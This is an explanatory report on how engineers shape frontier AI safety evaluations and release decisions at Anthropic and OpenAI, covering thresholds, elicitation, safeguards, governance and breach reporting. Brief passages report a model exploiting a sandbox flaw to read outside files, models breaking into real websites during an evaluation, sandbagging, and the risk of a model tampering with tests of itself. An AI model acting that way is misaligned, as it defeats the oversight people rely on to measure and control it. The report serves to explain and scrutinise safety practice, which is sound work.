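# How engineers take part in AI safety evaluations and model release decisions

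## From trained model to release: the work and who decides

After a company trains a large AI model, it must decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. At the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, this decision depends partly on safety evaluations, which are tests of what harm a model could do or tends to do. Engineers write and run many of these tests, and they build the protections that the results show are needed. They rarely make the release decision themselves, but they influence it, mostly through the evidence they produce and occasionally by objecting.

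Job titles differ between companies, but the work is divided roughly as follows. Research engineers design and code experiments on models, while software engineers build the systems on which models, tests and products run. Safety specialists have expertise in a risk area, such as virology or computer security, or study how models misbehave. Managers assign staff and computing power and set deadlines. Executives approve or refuse releases, and the board of directors oversees the executives.

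### Choosing the harms and writing the tests

The work begins with threat modelling. Safety specialists, often with outside experts, describe how someone might use the model to cause serious harm and what obstacles that person would currently face. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Managers' budget decisions matter here because a harm that nobody has the money to test for will not show up in the results.

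Companies also set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists such thresholds and conditions for halting deployment among the elements that a dozen companies' policies share. One threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches a higher threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a specialist whose expertise perhaps a few hundred people in the world share.

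No test directly checks whether a model fits a sentence like that, so someone has to turn it into tasks. The cheapest approach the Frontier Model Forum describes is to compare the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model the company already considers safe. This takes days. Where the new model looks stronger, testers check whether it supplies a skill that experts think amateurs lack, such as laboratory technique. This can take a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. The most expensive approach is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of an attack, and researchers compare how often they succeed with and without the model.

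Every task needs a grader, a procedure that marks an attempt as a success or a failure. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a mock computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text, which a few lines of code can check. Laboratory instructions are harder to mark. A virologist may have to write the marking scheme, a research engineer turns it into a grader that runs at scale, and a software engineer supplies the sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the model can do no damage. Grading errors affect the evaluation's result, and a grader that rejects correct answers can make a dangerous model look harmless.

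Someone must also choose the test score that represents the threshold. Testers often use expert human performance as the reference, reasoning that a novice who scores well below it, even with the model's help, has not overcome the barrier. The Frontier Model Forum counts choosing this score among the hardest parts of the work. Executives normally approve the wording of the threshold, but the people who wrote the test often choose the score. Some developers write down their scoring criteria before testing begins, which guards against changing them after seeing the results. The drawback is that testers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it.

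### Elicitation, and the difference ten attempts make

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Research engineers do most of the elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get a model to show its full ability in a test. They also test "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because an attacker may get around the refusals.

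Choices at this stage can change the result a great deal. In its February 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing many snapshots (copies saved at different points in training) and counting the best score that any of them achieved. In one automated test of AI research ability, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) as with the standard one. An engineer can therefore move a model's score across a threshold by changing only the scaffold.

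Companies acknowledge that their evaluations can underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its policy, includes a 2024 admission that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from OpenAI's policy that treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

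Simple arithmetic shows how much can hang on repeated attempts. Suppose that a model solves hacking tasks of a certain kind 15% of the time in one attempt, and that the threshold is 50%. The model is far below the line. Now give it ten attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.85^10, about 20%, and the chance of at least one success is

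1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80.

The same model, on the same tasks, is now well over the line.

Real attempts are not independent. They come from one model with one set of gaps in its knowledge, usually with the same prompt and tools, so an obstacle that stops the first attempt will often stop the other nine. If the model can never solve half the tasks and solves the other half 30% of the time, the average for a single attempt is still 15%, but ten attempts give 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^10), about 49%, which is just short of the threshold. If the model always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the extra attempts add nothing. As long as the model starts each attempt afresh, an uneven spread of difficulty can only pull the figure below 80%, though an attacker who learns from each failure and adjusts the next prompt might do better. Testers therefore need to run all ten attempts, since they cannot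 calculate the result from the single-attempt average.

How many attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone breaking into a server knows at once when an attempt has worked and can often make many, unless the failures set off an alarm. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may be unable to tell good instructions from bad, and each trial takes time and materials. Choosing the number of attempts is therefore a safety judgement, even if a research engineer makes it by typing a single setting into the code. Published scores differ in how many attempts they allow. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with thirty attempts per task, and 66% on CyberGym, another cyber test, with one.

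Testers also have to judge whether a poor result reflects a real lack of ability, a refusal, a broken tool or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

### Safeguards, reports and staged release

If the results put a model near or over a threshold, engineers build safeguards. Anthropic's plan of October 2024 had four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers (models that screen requests and answers as they pass), slower monitoring of completed exchanges, and procedures for finding and patching jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round the other defences. People or programs then red-team the model, which means they try to make it behave harmfully. If they succeed, the finding may be launch-blocking, meaning the release waits until someone resolves the problem. This work competes with other work. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that tighter security in the environments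 where it trains and tests models had taken substantial engineering work and had delayed its research at great cost.

The testing teams write up their findings, and the company publishes an account of its tests and safeguards as a system card. This account can include unflattering findings that the company did not consider serious enough to stop the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which runs to more than two hundred pages, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. It also reports that, during outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond the sandbox. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity, and the release went ahead.

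A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so a record of tests is not enough. Anthropic now recommends something close to this for the whole industry. It says a developer whose model could help amateurs make known weapons should give a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model. The company concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes such an argument good.

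Companies rarely release a model to everyone at once on the same terms. In a staged release, the company widens access step by step, for example from staff to trusted partners to the public, or gives different users different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Companies sometimes open the early stages while testing continues, because they can still change or withdraw the model. Doing so works for harms that build up gradually, but much less well for sudden ones. The earliest stage, use by staff, also gets less scrutiny than it might. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before its staff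 use a model widely.

Work continues after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and the investigation of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. Engineers update classifiers as new jailbreaks appear. Old test results also become outdated, because a better prompt or tool may bring out an ability that nobody could elicit at launch.

### Evidence, advice and decision

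Some people in this process produce the evidence, some advise on what it means, and some decide. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic tested the model and wrote a report, and a separate team critiqued the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's policy, then decided which safeguards the model required. OpenAI divides these roles similarly under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

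Research engineers hold most of the power over evidence, and senior ones may also advise. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers separate testers from the teams that build the models. Some also separate them from whoever makes the final decision, so that testers can judge safety without direct pressure from the project. The decision-maker must then weigh safety against the company's other priorities and take responsibility for the remaining risk. The obvious weakness is that an executive with a commercial interest in the launch can set the advice aside. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the advisory group, and it finds the lines of authority at Google DeepMind unclear. A board could act as a check, but outsiders cannot easily tell how strong a check it is. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's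 restructuring, writes that the board committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

Where testers sit in a company affects how much influence their evidence has. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The article's case for dividing the work is that testers who work beside the builders know the models better, and that a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored. Its case for a central team is that the team sees the risks together, and that regulators and staff can later hold it to account for its decision.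 The case for a central team seems stronger when a decision depends on several risks at once, as release decisions usually do.

Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models or review safety practices, add evidence that the company did not produce itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* presents them as a protection against self-confirmation. It says their findings help inform deployment decisions, which does not mean that the evaluators make those decisions.

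### When a model helps to test itself

AI systems now do part of the engineers' work. While preparing Opus 4.6 for release, Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could tamper with the measurement of its own abilities. It did not think the risk significant in this case because it had found no evidence of such aims, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, says that most of the published results come from Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days.

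The practice has since extended to reviewing assessments. The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes Claude's review of Anthropic's own assessment of the model's behaviour. In its current policy, Anthropic expects that AI systems will do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and it recommends that once they do, developers consider whether an AI has manipulated the key evidence. This shifts engineers' work from writing tests towards checking tests that a model wrote, and the value of those checks depends on how much time managers allow for them.

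### Questions to put to any release

The same job title can come with very different powers, so a few plain questions are a better guide to a particular release than an organisation chart.

- Who wrote the test? The author may work for the team that built the model, for a separate team or for an outside organisation, and a model may have written some of the code.
- Who set the pass mark, and did they set it before they saw the results?
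- Who could object, and to whom? An objection to a manager with a launch date to meet is worth less than one that a reviewer or the board has to answer.
- Who decided, and could that person overrule the advice?
- What happened to the release, and what happened to the objector? A company may delay a model and still punish the engineer who asked for the delay, and colleagues will remember that when they have a concern of their own.

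## Anthropic: staff judgement as evidence and a channel for reporting breaches

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had amended or rewritten it eight times by July 2026. Besides writing tests, engineers can affect decisions under the policy in two ways. Anthropic may ask them what they think a model can do and treat their answers as evidence, and they can report the company for breaking its own rules. The influence this gives them depends on what the rules require, which changed a great deal in February 2026.

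### Who drafts, reviews and approves

The main document under the current policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones, describing what they can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what safeguards are in place. It also explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

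Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy or develop next. After approving the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

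A 2025 pilot report gives some idea of how the commenting works. Anthropic (2025) gave the full text to its technical employees, its internal Stress-Testing Team and METR. It asked the team and METR whether the cuts in the public version were appropriate, and edited the report in response to their reviews.

An engineer's criticism therefore reaches the people who decide, and later the people who oversee them, but the policy does not require the chief executive or the RSO to answer it. The board and the trust normally hear about the decision only after the two executives have approved the report, whereas version 2.2 required the executives to inform them before a deployment. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already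 create.

Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. Without such a request, the policy requires a full external review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version also omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion. Staff help enforce this, since at least 200 employees see the complete report and can object if they think the public version hides too much. All staff with regular clearance had that access until July 2026, when Anthropic restricted it, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The rest of the staff now receive a version with minimal cuts.

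A model released between Risk Reports gets a system card and needs the RSO's approval. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

### What the company stopped promising

The older policy, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), tied test results to consequences much more directly. Testers had to show that a model was well short of each capability threshold. If they could not, the company had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply a stronger set of safeguards. These numbered sets were called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If the safeguards were not ready, the company had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security against theft, delete the model's weights,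 the learned numbers that make it work. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until security was good enough.

This rule helped engineers because an inconclusive test counted against the model. An engineer still building a required safeguard could also say that the launch had to wait, since the company had publicly promised that it would. In its explanation of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic says the need to comply with the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025.

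Anthropic could always weaken the promise. A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The board could also change the policy at any time.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. The company also said that government action had been slow and that one developer alone might be unable to build the safeguards needed at the higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its own top standard for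 protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

This last argument has some merit. Anthropic had left the higher safety levels mostly undefined, so it could have taken the less candid option of defining them in a way that was easy to meet. It says it preferred to admit the problem.

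Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. Version 3.1 added in April that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but an engineer cannot use this to insist on one.

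Anthropic hopes that a published list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, will keep up the internal pressure. It describes the goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. A team that misses a target has to explain itself, which seems a much weaker form of pressure than the rule in version 2.2 that a team could not launch without a required safeguard.

### Sixteen employees and one question

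Staff opinions became more important as the tests became less informative. Version 2.2 set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A model that crossed it would need ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

The company had automated tests for this kind of ability, but by the time it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of them had saturated: models scored too well for the tests to show what abilities they still lacked. Anthropic had also used the model to debug some of its own evaluations, which was another reason to want evidence from people. The system card for the previous model, Opus 4.5, had already listed an internal survey of model use among the autonomy evaluations. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey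 to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the survey, in which sixteen employees took part. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. At first, eleven people chose "unlikely", the lowest available answer, which was defined as a chance below 50%. The other five gave different answers.

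Anthropic then contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or that they rated the model less highly on reflection. Its Risk Report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) criticises Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one. METR's more accurate version is that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report accordingly.

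Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers suggested more risk. Asking them what they meant was reasonable, since a question about a "drop-in replacement" is easy to misread, but asking only them could skew the results. Suppose four of the sixteen had misunderstood the question, two overstating the model's ability and two understating it. Following up only on the worrying answers would correct the overstatements but leave the understatements in the results. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting everyone. METR also thought that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it was given in this case.

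The answer options were a bigger problem. Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw no chance at all. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. It also recommended more neutral wording. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, its opening line stated that staff's answers would help rule that level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording a minor issue and the answer scale a significant one, which seems right.

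It is also unclear whether staff can accurately estimate AI's effect on their own work. METR doubts that they can, based on its experience running controlled trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, the sixteen participants reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, averaging 152%. Some of that spread must come from differences between jobs, but participants may also have been measuring different things.

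Staff opinion is still useful, because people who work with a model every day notice failures that no benchmark tests for. SmarterX reports that staff thought Opus 4.6 could handle days of work on its own but could not yet manage tasks lasting a week. That is more useful than a yes or no, because another engineer can check it. Anthropic also gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and some results from its own monitoring for signs of faster AI progress. This material lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not by enough to settle the question without outside evidence.

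### What depended on the answer

Anthropic acknowledged the weakness of its evidence in a notice of February 10, 2026, writing that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had decided that the model did not cross the threshold. The model already had ASL-3 protections, and the sabotage report covered much of what the written argument would have had to cover, so a different survey result might have changed less than critics feared. But Anthropic published the report shortly after the launch, so outsiders could not examine it before the public had the model.

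METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it did not think the Risk Report had shown this. METR relied instead on its own test results and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company does not have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

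METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had tested for the wrong thing. A model could greatly speed up AI research without completely replacing researchers, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose only the direction. That model would have fallen below the survey's threshold if it could not do the whole job of an entry-level researcher.

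One limitation of the review was that Anthropic could veto its publication under the terms of the pilot. Anthropic let a critical review appear without redactions, and METR says it wants to end the general veto in future. The current RSP allows external reviewers to publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except confidential information.

In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reacted to the survey with "Yikes". He thought Anthropic was right to release the model and that other companies had worse systems, but he objected to Anthropic relying on its staff's word once its usual tests could no longer rule out the danger. In the second part of his review, he wrote that the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. His support for the release is compatible with this criticism, because Anthropic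 could make the right decision about one model using a method that would fail on a more capable one.

The threshold has since changed. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed to two years of normal progress in one year, or seems about to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Progress compounds, so if a normal year has the effect of increasing computing power ninefold, a doubled year has the effect of increasing it 9 × 9 = 81 times. According to the policy, this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, so staff could report working twice as fast even when the threshold is far off. Assessing the threshold requires measurements of the kind METR recommended, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more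 efficient.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 includes scores for how far models could substitute for the company's researchers, though these are hard to interpret. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release Model 2 but is not slowing development broadly.

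### The breaches Anthropic admitted in 2024

An employee who wants to report a breach first needs a rule that is clear enough to break. The first version of the RSP had several. In October 2024, after a year under it, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It completed its latest round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
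- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, including chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers.
- In one risk area it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin, a gap between the model and the danger level equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. It said that the extra three days had allowed testers to improve their elicitation. A better test three days late is probably more useful than a worse one on time. In response to the weak elicitation, Anthropic began to track such gaps systematically. In the other cases it changed the policy, extending the deadline to six months, clarifying the rule about tasks and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed to be more flexible.

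Each of these changes is defensible, but together they made future breaches harder to identify. An engineer can show that a company missed a three-month deadline, but can only offer an opinion on whether a "strong argument" for safety is strong enough.

### Reporting a breach

Anthropic revised its policy on reporting breaches internally in February 2026 and published the revision in March. The revision added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the RSP. The informal option is useful because an engineer may not know whether a skipped test counts as a breach and may not want to accuse colleagues to find out.

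Employees can also make a formal report, under their own name or anonymously. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed the published policy and found that anonymous reports go through a tool from the compliance company NAVEX. It interprets the policy as probably letting outside research partners and organisations that evaluate models use the channel too.

The RSP requires the company to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report proves right, and record the report and the findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public. It must protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The RSP also bars it from imposing non-disparagement terms (contract clauses against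 criticising the company) in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

In one respect this is stricter than version 2.2, under which the RSO regularly told the board about "substantial" cases and general trends, and judged which cases were substantial. A quarterly account of every report makes it harder to keep an awkward one from the board.

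The RSO approves decisions about models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and by default receives reports that someone has broken it. An engineer who thinks a launch broke the rules may therefore be complaining to one of the two people who approved it. To address this, Anthropic lets staff complain instead to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. When the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

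This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. The RSO is still responsible for interpreting the policy, so an investigator who finds a rule ambiguous may have to ask the person who applied it. The RSP also has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the decisions jointly with the RSO.

A more serious limit is that the channel covers suspected breaches of the RSP and, as AIWI points out, is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic told staff to report other misconduct and violations of the law under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote its review. The channel also doesn't cover an engineer who believes a model is too dangerous to release even though everyone followed the procedure. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised separate ways for staff to raise concerns about the overall level of risk from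 its models, but the governance section of version 3.4 does not repeat that promise. Staff can still comment on a draft Risk Report and argue with their managers. If that fails, they can resign and speak publicly, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, though the law may not protect them.

### What is left to report

The rewrite changed what counts as a breach. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4.

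| What happens | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold without the matching safeguards | A breach, unless Anthropic applies equivalent interim measures or withdraws the model | Not a breach in itself. Anthropic must discuss the gap in a Risk Report, and must delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors |
| Anthropic weakens a safeguard it has described | A breach if the protection falls below the required standard | A breach if Anthropic does not track and report a noteworthy change |
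| Leaders go ahead mainly because rivals create similar risks | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | A breach unless the board and the trust approve the Risk Report |
| Leaders do not inform the board and the trust | A breach if they deploy the model first | A breach if they do not share the report promptly after approving it |
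| A manager punishes someone for reporting a breach | A breach | A breach |

Staff therefore have less to report about safeguards than before, but at least as much about disclosure and procedure. The rule about marginal risk also gives the board and the trust a power they did not have before. The changes are bad for an engineer who is concerned that a safeguard does not work, because the company can now comply by saying so in its next report, but they are better for one who thinks the company is misleading the public.

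The August 2026 Risk Report shows both sides of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. A software setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges. Outside suppliers had vetted the contractors, many of them inadequately.

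This seems to fall short of version 2.2, which was in force for most of that time. It allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logs, gave equivalent assurance. With no log of flagged exchanges, there was little for employees to notice and report. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

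Another failure also went unnoticed. thezvi points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic found out only through a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

The duty to disclose did have an effect in the contractors' case. Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and in August the company corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low". It did so without an outside review of the August report. The trust had the power to request one but had not used it.

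Anthropic also raised its current rating for misalignment, the risk that models act on harmful goals of their own, from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents had made it less certain. According to The Next Web, senior people at the company argued for and against the change. The public knows about the disagreement because Anthropic asked Claude to review the draft, gave it access to internal documents and messages, and published its review. The RSP requires the company to send internal feedback on a Risk Report to the board and the trust, but does not require it to publish staff objections.

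## OpenAI's release reviews and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The people who test models at OpenAI cannot stop a release, because the company's leadership has the final say. But in September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests of the model went badly.

OpenAI set out its release procedure in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping novices create known biological weapons, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger,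 such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

### Two reports and a recommendation

Testers first run automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold. The testers put the results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework's first version, in which OpenAI gave this work to a dedicated Preparedness team. OpenAI divided that team's duties among other groups in 2026.

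The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from several parts of OpenAI, reviews the report. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by experts. The SAG considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores, so an engineer's note that a grader was faulty can matter as much as the score itself.

A Safeguards Report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes. For instance, it might advise giving a model with strong biology skills only to vetted laboratories. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing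 the risk.

### When leadership rejects the advice

Under the framework, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". Leadership means the chief executive or a designee, who also decides whether to accept any remaining risk. According to an appendix, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so leadership can decide without waiting for it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group.

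OpenAI sets no special procedure for rejecting the SAG's advice. Leadership does not have to answer the SAG's arguments or refer the disagreement to the board. The company promises to record the SAG's decision and reasoning, and to publish its own reasons for major releases, but it does not promise to reveal that the SAG advised against a release.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it also said the committee could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. But the committee can use this power only if it knows that a release may need blocking. A rule that automatically sent it every rejected recommendation would make that power much more useful.

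Under the framework, engineers outside the SAG can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. This is useful because it lets them tell when leadership has overruled the SAG. They can also raise concerns about breaches of the framework or about how the company is applying it. Overruling the SAG is not a breach, so a complaint about it would have to be about how the company was applying the framework.

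### When a rival is less careful

The most disputed part of the April 2025 text lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's.

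OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once a rival has released an unprotected model. This is a version of the marginal-risk argument, which Anthropic's policy also addresses. The company says it added the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in what other developers release.

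The main objection is that the clause gives the least careful company influence over everyone else's standards. It is easy to be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in risk. Suppose five companies relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the overall risk by 2%, which it does not consider meaningful. Together they raise the risk by about 10% (1.02^5 − 1).

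For engineers, the clause means that a missing safeguard could stop blocking a launch even though the model has not changed. The SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and the duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly does not clearly apply to that judgement. The argument for the clause is strongest when the rival's model offers exactly the same dangerous help, and weaker when a second unprotected model would give attackers skills that the first one lacked.

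### New reports and a new power to pause

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says is meant to show how its practices meet new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company still based its own approach on its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds the risks of manipulation and of losing control of a model.

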